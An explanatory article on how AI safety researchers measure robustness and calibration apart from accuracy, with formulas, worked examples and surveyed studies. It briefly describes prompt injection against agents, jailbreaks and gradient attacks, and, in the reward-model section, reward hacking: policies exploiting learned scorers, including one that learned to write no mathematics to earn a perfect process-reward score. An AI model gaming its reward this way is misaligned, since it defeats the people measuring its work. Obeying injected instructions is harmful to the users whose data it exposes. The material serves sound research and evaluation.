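# Why robustness and calibration are treated separately from accuracy in AI safety

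## What accuracy, robustness and calibration measure

Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, measure a machine-learning model's robustness and calibration separately from its accuracy. Accuracy is how often the model gets the right answer on ordinary inputs. Robustness is how well it does when accidents such as a dirty lens or a typing error degrade the inputs, or when someone alters them to make the model fail. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty of them should be right.

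Most of the formulas come from image classification and carry over, with some strain, to chatbots and other systems built on language models.

### Accuracy

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, say a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its makers collect examples, each a pair of an input and its right label y, and fit the function to them. Statisticians treat these examples as random draws from a probability distribution D, the training distribution. One can think of D as the whole process that produced the photographs: these cameras, in these places, at this time of year. Accuracy is the chance that the classifier is right on a fresh draw from the same process:

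accuracy = P( f(x) = y ), for (x, y) from D

Nobody has D itself, so testers hold back some of the examples from training and count the share that the classifier labels correctly.

Accuracy is an average, so a mistake that occurs once in ten thousand photographs lowers it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, whatever the photograph shows. It also depends on the distribution of the data used to measure it. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer in which the training images come from three hospitals and the final test images come from another. The task is the same, but the test slides come from a different laboratory and scanner. Researchers call such a difference between training inputs and the inputs in use a distribution shift. Accuracy on slides from the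 original three hospitals does not measure how well the model performs under that shift.

### Corruption robustness

One way to go beyond D is to take its inputs and spoil them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, start from a family C of corruption functions, each of which turns a clean image into a degraded one, and define corruption robustness as the average accuracy over the family:

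corruption robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ), for (x, y) from D

Ideally, the average weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. The corruptions do not depend on the classifier, so fog, for example, is the same for every model.

Hendrycks and Dietterich created the ImageNet-C test set by applying 15 types of corruption to images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions include sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every image. Classifiers should not be trained on these versions, because the test is meant to measure how well they handle corruptions absent from their training data.

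Averaging raw error rates over such a set would be a bit unfair, because some corruptions are simply harder (fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does). So Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a fixed old model, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Write E(f, c, s) for the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is then

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

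and the mean of the 15 corruption errors is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

A classifier can get a low mCE just by being good at clean images. To isolate the damage that the corruption does, the relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ ( E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean) ) / Σₛ ( E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean) )

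The mean of these over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank classifiers differently. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AlexNet errs on 40% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, classifier A on 20% and 50%, and classifier B on 35% and 55%. A has the lower corruption error, 62.5% (50/80) against 68.75% (55/80). But fog raises A's error rate by 30 points and B's by only 20, compared with 40 for AlexNet, so B has the lower relative corruption error, 50% (20/40) against 75% (30/40). A is the better choice for driving in fog, but the relative figure better shows whether researchers have made classifiers less sensitive to fog rather than better at classifying images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich found real classifiers for which the two measures give conflicting results.

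Other researchers separate robustness from accuracy with simpler arithmetic. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) subtracts clean accuracy from accuracy on noisy inputs and divides the difference by clean accuracy. Corso and colleagues divide accuracy under a shift by ordinary accuracy, so 1 means no loss. When two papers disagree about whether a model is robust, it helps to check first whether they corrected for ordinary accuracy.

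### Adversarial robustness

Now let somebody choose the change after studying the classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the attacker a set of allowed changes δ, take for each input the change that does the most damage, and only then average over inputs:

adversarial risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f(x + δ), y ) ], for (x, y) from D

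E is the average, and the loss grows as the classifier's output gets further from the right label. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the attacker's budget. For CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, the most common budget lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Changes that small are often invisible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also uses this budget.

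Testers usually report the same idea as robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (2020) defines for its public leaderboard as the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. Robust accuracy can be much lower than accuracy averaged over the changes. If a photograph has a thousand allowed variants and the classifier fails on one of them, the photograph counts as 99.9% correct in the average but as a failure in robust accuracy.

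Adversarial robustness is hard to measure because nobody can try every possible change to an input. Testers run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs the model still gets right. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out that this result is an upper bound on the true figure, since somebody may yet find a stronger attack. Corruption scores don't have this problem because testers can run every corruption on the list.

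A gradient-based attack works out, for each pixel, which direction of change would raise the classifier's loss, and pushes all the pixels that way within the budget, in one step or in many small ones. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to fool it, with their right labels attached, so that it learns to classify them correctly. The one-step attack, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) calls the fast gradient sign method, fits on a line:

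δ = ε · sign( gradient of the loss with respect to x )

In Mądry and colleagues' formula, attacking a model means solving the inner maximisation, and adversarial training means adjusting the model's parameters to lower that maximum.

A small ε is only one way to describe an attacker, and for many purposes a poor one, because an attacker may make visible changes, such as spray-painting an object. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks anyone who claims that a defence works to first state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, a claim of adversarial robustness is incomplete because it doesn't specify which attacks it covers.

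### Calibration

Classifiers are often highly confident when altered images fool them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. None of the measures described so far would capture that confidence, because they depend only on the classifier's answers.

Confidence is a number p between 0 and 1 that a classifier returns along with its label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

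P( f(x) = y, given confidence p ) = p, for every p

A finite test cannot check this at every value of p. So testers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × | accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin |

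Here is the calculation for ten invented predictions, six of them right, in bins of width 0.2.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.96 right, 0.94 wrong, 0.92 right, 0.90 right | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.78 wrong, 0.70 right, 0.62 wrong | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
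| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.55 right, 0.45 wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.18. This model is overconfident, by 18 percentage points on average.

The RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ over bins of weight × gap² )

It comes to 0.22 for the table. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) compares the two versions and notes that the squared one penalizes large gaps more heavily. With the same bins, the squared version is never smaller than the other.

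Both depend on the bins. With bins of width 0.1, the ECE of the same ten predictions rises from 0.18 to 0.29, though the model has not changed. Ten predictions are far too few, and the effect shrinks with thousands. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while *AugMix* (2019) puts 100 predictions in each bin and lets the widths vary, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, reviews the known shortcomings of ECE and observes that it is still widely used, perhaps because it is easy to understand.

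The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score for the ten predictions is 0.239, and lower is better. It is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. The Brier score does this because exaggerating one's confidence makes the expected score worse over many forecasts.

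Brier's example has ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would be perfectly calibrated on that record but would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier's version of the score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The constant forecast scores 0.42, and the actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, score 0.19.

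The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common way to measure discrimination is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. In the table this happens in 17 of 24 pairs, or 71%. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be 0 and its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its Brier score would be 0.240, almost the same as before. Two very different models can have the same Brier score because it combines calibration with discrimination.

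A model can do well on calibration and badly on accuracy, or the reverse. *AugMix* notes that a classifier which guesses at random and spreads its probability evenly over the labels is approximately calibrated. With ten labels, it is right about 10% of the time and its confidence is about 10%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the opposite case, a model that is always right but attaches 0% confidence to every answer, which makes its calibration error 100%.

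### Language models and agents

Most of this also applies to a language model that answers exam questions, because it is similar enough to a classifier. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a framework for testing many models on many tasks, gives example results for one model on one task: 0.571 of the answers match exactly, the ECE over ten bins is 0.221, and 0.551 of the answers still match after changes to the wording of the inputs.

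For text, the corruptions are synonyms and typing errors rather than fog and blur. *CLEVA* (2023), a test platform for Chinese language models, randomly replaces words with synonyms, swaps characters, and substitutes wrong words that sound alike. It then scores each question by the model's worst result among the variants. This score measures corruption robustness, not the true worst case, because the variants are random. An attacker who searched for the most damaging variant would probably find something worse.

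Agents are systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Their inputs can go wrong in more ways because they include much more than the user's request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword every task five times, with the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences of real users. They divided the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the ratio at 1. They also made the agent's environment less reliable. In one test, a fifth of tool calls met a simulated fault such as a timeout, and in another, the data came back with renamed fields and different date formats.

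The hostile counterpart for agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. A web page might contain a line telling the agent to forward the user's emails. There is no natural ε for this, because sentences aren't separated by small measurable distances the way images are. The threat model has to define the allowed changes instead. For example, it might let the attacker write anything on one web page but not change the user's request or the agent's software. Rabanser and colleagues list prompt injection among the threats to agents but don't test attacks, so a good score for rewordings in their results is not evidence that an agent can resist an attacker.

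A language model's confidence can be measured in two ways. The first uses the probability the model computes for each piece of text it produces, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* takes this approach. The second is to ask the model. After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked it how sure it was of its solution on a scale from 0 to 100, with the record of its work still in view. They divided the answer by 100 and compared it with whether the task had succeeded. The ECE, the discrimination measure and the Brier score can then be calculated as they would be for an image classifier. The stated number may not reflect the model's internal probability, but calibration requires only that it match the success rate.

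### Which inputs count, and what gets scored

Formally, the four quantities differ in the inputs they range over and in what they take from each input.

| Quantity | Inputs that count | What the score takes from them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Draws from D | The average of right and wrong answers |
| Corruption robustness | Draws from D after a corruption from a fixed family | The average of right and wrong answers |
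| Adversarial robustness | Everything an attacker can turn a draw from D into | The worst case for each draw, then the average over draws |
| Calibration | Draws from D, or any other set the tester picks | The gap between stated confidence and the rate of being right |

Accuracy puts very few limits on the other three measures. It depends only on the labels that f gives to inputs from D, so rewriting f everywhere outside D would leave it unchanged. Changing every confidence but no labels would also leave it unchanged, which is what happens when one divides a neural network's raw output scores by a positive constant. The one strict limit is that robust accuracy can never be higher than accuracy on the same inputs, because an attacker may always choose to change nothing. Otherwise, whether the four measures rise together depends on the models that people train, and only measurement can settle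 it.

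## The view that safety needs more than accuracy

Some researchers think that anyone worried about harm should track all four measures. This doesn't follow merely from the fact that a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. These researchers don't deny that accuracy matters, but they object that it counts all mistakes equally, on inputs that nobody chose to make the system fail. The harm a system does depends on which mistakes it makes, who can cause them, and whether a person notices in time.

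### How robustness and calibration became safety topics

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. All five concern accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design, so hostile attack is not among them. One is distribution shift. Their running example, a cleaning robot, might learn to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then use them in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it had never seen a pet before. They want a system in unfamiliar conditions to often perform well anyway, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. The first goal is robustness and the second is close to calibration.

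*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives more attention to attackers and lists three common reasons for studying them. A real adversary may attack the system. Taking an adversary's point of view also helps estimate worst-case behaviour where no adversary exists, as with a self-driving car's vision system. And resistance to attack gives researchers a way to track how far the field has come that is "orthogonal to performance". The idea also appeared in official guidance that year. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, an Alan Turing Institute guide for the British public sector, told project teams to pursue accuracy, reliability, security and robustness as distinct objectives under the heading of safety.

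Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) made the fullest case for this view in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They divide the field into withstanding hazards, identifying hazards, steering AI systems, and reducing the dangers of the setting in which people use them. They place robustness to rare events and adversaries under withstanding hazards, and calibration under identifying hazards because it is meant to help human operators know when to trust a system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares this agenda with the 2016 one and notes that the later one defines "safety" more broadly, to include monitoring and the systems around the AI.

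In *PIXMIX*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) grouped five properties as "safety measures" to be reported in addition to test accuracy: robustness to corruptions, consistent predictions, resistance to adversaries, calibration and the detection of anomalous inputs. They also offered a training method that improved all five. The separate listing has lasted at least for adversarial robustness, which still has its own research area in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

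### Rare conditions can carry most of the harm

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues use stop signs to show how many unusual cases there can be. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. A driver should ignore one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but a mistake in any of them can cause a crash.

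Suppose a driving system meets a million stop signs, of which 999,000 are ordinary and 1,000 are strange. It misreads one ordinary sign in 1,000, and each of these 999 errors causes one unit of harm, such as a needless delay. It also misreads half of the strange signs, and each of these 500 errors causes 1,000 units. The system's accuracy is 99.85%, and the strange signs account for 99.8% of the harm. Fixing every ordinary error would raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and remove 0.2% of the harm. Fixing half of the errors on strange signs would remove half of the harm but raise accuracy by only 0.025 points, so an engineer who chose between the two fixes by accuracy would choose the one that prevents less harm.

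One reply is to weight errors by how much harm they cause, as Leslie recommends when some errors are worse than others. This would rank the two fixes correctly, so the argument counts against plain accuracy but not against averages in general. But the weighted average needs a good estimate of the error rate on strange signs, and a random test set of 10,000 signs would contain about ten of them. Testers therefore have to collect such cases or make them. ImageNet-C, for example, contains images altered to simulate bad weather and bad cameras.

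Some conditions have never occurred, so there is no record of how often to expect them. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and then to one another, wiping out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They don't think matching human performance would be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly groups of people handle such events. They also don't expect the market to solve the problem, because companies have much less reason to prepare for conditions no customer has ever met than for those customers meet every week.

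### An attacker can repeat a rare failure

A malware filter that wrongly passes one malicious file in 1,000 would be respectable if malicious files were random draws from the test distribution. But a malware author can keep altering a file until a version gets through. If each version has an independent one-in-1,000 chance, the probability that at least one gets through is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. The author can then send the successful version to every target. The filter will fail on every copy, though its accuracy on the original test set has not changed.

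A defender can therefore use the error rate to estimate roughly how long a blind search would take, but it is of little use for predicting how often the filter will fail afterwards. A search that uses the filter's own gradients would usually be much quicker. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a file that evades the filter need not resemble any harmless program. They want research on attacks that people can see and on attacks the defender did not foresee.

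*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes the ultimate goal as a model with low worst-case risk as well as low average risk. It treats attacks as a workable proxy for the worst case, which makes them worth studying even where nobody is attacking. This proxy is limited because robust accuracy, the model's accuracy under attack, is still an average over inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% does not show which samples are easiest to attack or how small a change is enough to make the model fail on them.

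Attackers still get through, even against the companies with the most to spend on defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. It also reports that developers' work on robustness has greatly increased the effort an attack requires. The argument that one failure is enough assumes that attackers can put in enough effort to find one. A company that keeps its model private, limits queries and patches exploits quickly may therefore be reasonably safe with a model that is far from perfect.

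### A scoring model faces the same pressure from the system it trains

The next argument applies even without a human attacker. Companies often train a chatbot using a second network, called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training pushes the chatbot towards that kind.

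Amodei and colleagues describe a system that optimises a reward function as having an adversarial relationship with it. A learned reward function that takes in many variables may be exploitable if its scores are far too high along even one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions must be adversarially robust. On this view, research on fooling image classifiers is also research on stopping powerful optimisers from exploiting their reward functions, which is why people with little interest in manipulated images care about it.

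The main evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, whose judgements are expensive. From its labels on 100,000 comparisons, they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score as well. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is chosen.

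In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. For best-of-n the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β how fast the improvement decays. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so it has passed at least one real prediction.

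If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high proxy scores would still raise the true score, though more slowly than the proxy score, because it would select partly for noise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to distribution shift, meaning that the optimised answers leave the range of the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

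Some evidence in the same paper counts against treating robustness separately from accuracy. Larger proxies held up better, and there was weak evidence that two proxies with equal loss on ordinary held-out data withstand optimisation equally well. If so, improving the reward model in the ordinary way would be enough. Newer results suggest otherwise. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that the most heavily adversarially trained reward model had a worse held-out loss than an ordinary one, but the policies trained with it were better. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that the reward model ranked first on a standard benchmark gave meaningless text higher scores than good reference answers.

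*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training can find such weaknesses without the deliberate search that Zhang and colleagues used to find the gibberish. Tiwari and colleagues studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They trained a small language model on problems from a mathematics competition, with those scores as its only reward. With one reward model, scores rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. Rewording the solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score. With the other reward model, scores reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to stop after writing that it would solve the problem step by step, since a solution with no mathematics contains no wrong step.

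That second reward model had resisted a direct attack, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Its scores fell instead. A model can evidently pass one test of adversarial robustness and fail completely against a different optimiser. However, the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were probably too hard for it, so training could do little to improve its actual problem-solving. A stronger policy might have had less to gain from exploiting the reward model.

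More data does help, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the optimiser is allowed. Once K is large enough, doubling the gain means multiplying log M by four. Constants aside, somebody who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The derivation treats the quality of each possible answer as independent of the others, which is a drastic simplification, but the formula fitted experiments with real language models closely.

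*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies learned models of how an environment responds to actions. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, and that the corresponding result for reward functions is a special case. A single misranked pair makes a model exploitable, so the theorem does not imply that the resulting harm is large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a system can avoid a relaxed version of the problem.

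### Misplaced confidence switches off the safeguard

In many systems, the model handles the cases it is sure about and passes the rest to a person. Amodei and colleagues describe how this fails when a classifier gives a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. The error then causes the harm that human review was meant to prevent.

Suppose two models each make 100,000 decisions and get 5,000 wrong, so both are 95% accurate. Suppose also that a person reviews every decision with a confidence below 90% and corrects any errors. Model A gives a confidence below 90% for 10,000 decisions, including 4,000 of its errors. Model B gives a confidence of 99% for every decision.

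| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 95% | 95% |
| Cases sent to a person | 10,000 | 0 |
| Errors the person corrects | 4,000 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Error rate among unreviewed cases | 1.1% | 5% |

Model B would need to be 99% accurate to do as well as model A does with its reviewer. However, the reviewer also has to look at 6,000 cases that model A got right. The advantage shrinks if the reviewer misses some errors. A reviewer who caught three errors in four would leave 2,000 in place, which is still far fewer than 5,000.

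Model A does better because its confidence separates doubtful cases from safe ones, which is discrimination. Supporters usually present the case for this view as an argument for calibration instead. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, say that people need to know when to trust a system and when to override it, and offer better calibration as the way to tell them. But model B's calibration error is only 4 percentage points, the gap between its 99% confidence and its 95% accuracy, which many people would call good. Like the forecaster who always said 30%, a model that always gave 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, and it would still let all 5,000 errors through.

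*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) splits the Brier score into two terms. The first is the squared calibration error. The second, the refinement term, averages a(1 − a), where a is the actual rate of right answers at each level of confidence. Model B scores 0.0016 on the first and 0.0475 on the second. If model A's stated confidences match its actual success rates, 98.9% in the unflagged group and 60% in the flagged one, it scores 0 and 0.034. Most of the difference between the models is in the refinement term, which reflects discrimination when models are equally accurate.

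Handover always needs discrimination, and it also needs calibration when nobody can reset the threshold. A model could pick out the same 10,000 doubtful cases as model A but give them all a confidence of 95%. None would fall below the 90% threshold, so all 5,000 errors would get through. An operator with enough labelled cases could see the problem and raise the threshold to 97%. But after a distribution shift there may be no labelled cases, as Amodei and colleagues point out, and the operator then has to trust the model's stated confidence.

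### What the case assumes

All four arguments show that good accuracy does not guarantee safety. Justifying a separate field of research also requires the premise that the other properties won't improve by themselves as developers pursue accuracy and general ability. If they did, it would still make sense to measure them to check, but researchers would have much less reason to devote scarce effort to improving them.

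Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, later became sceptical of settling this premise by argument. He wrote *Safetywashing*'s lists of arguments for and against each research area, under headings that call them "dubious". One argument for work on adversarial robustness compares attacks to poisons, since a person who becomes more resistant to toxins does not become noticeably more intelligent. One argument against it is that a superintelligent system would surely not be fooled by a few altered pixels. Both sound plausible, and *Safetywashing* concludes that only measurements across many models can decide between them.

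The arguments also depend on circumstances. The argument about attackers applies only if someone has a motive and enough access to search for failures. A spam filter will certainly face such people, but a tool for sorting a museum's photographs may not. The argument about handover applies only if a person has the time and skill to judge the flagged cases. An agent that takes thousands of actions an hour may not have such a person, although it could still use its confidence to decide when to stop. The arguments also support different properties, so accepting one does not commit a developer to the whole list of "safety measures".

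The case for this view looks weakest on rare conditions, because more data and more capable models address that problem directly. For example, an unusual stop sign that a model misreads today can be added to next year's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the problem to get harder because future systems would work in larger and more connected environments, but this was a forecast about those environments. With attackers and optimisers, there is a more specific reason to expect the difficulty to last, since better models can also help them find the model's mistakes.

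## The view that better models improve all of them

Someone can accept that rare conditions, attackers and misplaced confidence all cause harm and still doubt that researchers should work on them separately. On this view, a failure of robustness is just a mistake on an unusual input, and misplaced confidence is a mistake about how likely an answer is to be right. Developers already put enormous effort into reducing mistakes, so both problems should shrink without a research field of their own.

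### Robustness as a part of ability

The basic argument is about generalisation, or doing well on inputs absent from the training data. Nobody would call a classifier good if it recognised only the photographs it had trained on. One that also recognises a stop sign in fog, or with a sticker across it, has learned more about stop signs, and that is much of what people mean by a better classifier. The version Hendrycks included in his lists for Ren and colleagues is that a more robust model must have better internal representations, and that better generalisation is what intelligence consists of.

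His example is self-driving cars. In 2024 they were not in wide use because they were not robust enough, so making them more robust would make them more capable. If that is right, the companies that build them already have enough reason to make them robust. But a company could make its cars robust through years of targeted work on rare conditions, which is what people who want separate treatment recommend. The view needs the stronger claim that robustness arrives as a by-product of general improvement.

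A related argument is that a few altered pixels would not fool a superintelligent system. Such changes do not fool people, so a system that falls for them must see worse than people do in some respect, and scaling up should fix that. Hendrycks also lists the replies that people fall for optical illusions despite the long evolution of human vision, and that attackers grow more capable too. A system immune to altered pixels might still act on a forged email.

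### What perfect accuracy would guarantee

Rabanser and colleagues discuss a tidier argument as an objection to their own work on agents. An agent with 100% accuracy always succeeds, so it is perfectly consistent across runs and can claim certainty every time without being overconfident. They compare this with fairness, where a classifier that never errs cannot err more often for one group of people than for another.

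They reply that this view is correct only in the limit of perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Short of that limit, two agents with the same accuracy can differ a great deal. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so its owner can identify those tasks and stop assigning them to it. This isn't possible if the other agent fails on different tasks in each run.

For consistency, we can calculate how close to the limit a model has to be before the argument has some force. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The result is 1 if each task has the same outcome on every run, and 0 if each task succeeds on half its runs. An agent with overall accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², which is the score it gets if it succeeds at the same rate on every task. At 60% accuracy,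 consistency can therefore be anything from 0.04 to 1. At 90% it is at least 0.64, and at 99% at least 0.96.

Calibration is more loosely tied to accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time can get its calibration error down to one percentage point by claiming certainty on every answer, but its accuracy does not ensure that it will. Higher accuracy does not make discrimination any easier, since the model still has to tell the 1% of its answers that are wrong from the rest.

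The reply is now weaker for the many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 and that models have since nearly solved, but it still has force. Even a score of 100% on a benchmark does not guarantee any minimum accuracy on degraded or hostile inputs. Perfect accuracy would ensure robustness only if it covered every input that anybody could supply. The argument would then be true by definition, and it would give no reason to expect such a model. People also give longer tasks to better models. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues expect benchmark designers to keep producing harder tests, which would keep measured accuracy short of perfect for the foreseeable future.

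### A test across many models

If the view is right, models with more general ability should do better on tests of robustness and calibration. Ren and colleagues checked this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. They were worried about what they call safetywashing, which is presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. A company could do this with any safety score that rises whenever it trains a larger model.

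They first gave each language model a single score for ability. They ran the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and rescaled the results on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weights w (with squares adding up to 1) that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible from model to model:

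capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ × (rescaled result of model i on benchmark j)

Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so the sum works much like an average. It captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen-1.5 model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Ability measured this way is largely a matter of scale, since its rank correlation with the amount of computation used in training was 96.5% among base models.

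The capabilities correlation is the Spearman rank correlation between this score and a safety score. Ren and colleagues turned the safety scores round where necessary, so that higher always means safer. Only the order of the models counts. If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that the five ablest models, in order, come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

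For image models, accuracy on ImageNet replaced the ability score. Calibration was instead compared with accuracy on the same questions or images, such as the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues report that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, and that the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They call correlations below 40% low.

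| Test | Models | Correlation with ability or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI: questions collected because they fooled earlier language models | Chat | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE: questions altered with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | Chat | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++: the same idea with stronger attacks | Chat | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Chat | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model (TAP) | Chat | −42.8% |
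| Jailbreaks found by a gradient search (GCG) | Chat | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | Ordinary image classifiers | 97.9% |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet, budget 8 out of 255 | Adversarially trained image classifiers | −41.8% |
| Brier score on MMLU | Chat | 95.5% |
| Brier score on ImageNet | Ordinary image classifiers | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error on MMLU | Chat | 20.1% |
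| RMS calibration error on ImageNet | Ordinary image classifiers | 15.2% |

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a chatbot do something its developer trained it to refuse.

Tests said to measure the same property appear at opposite ends of this table. A researcher who measured adversarial robustness with ImageNet-A would conclude that better models solve it, but one who used a gradient attack would conclude the opposite. The same is true of calibration, because the Brier score also reflects accuracy, while the RMS calibration error does not.

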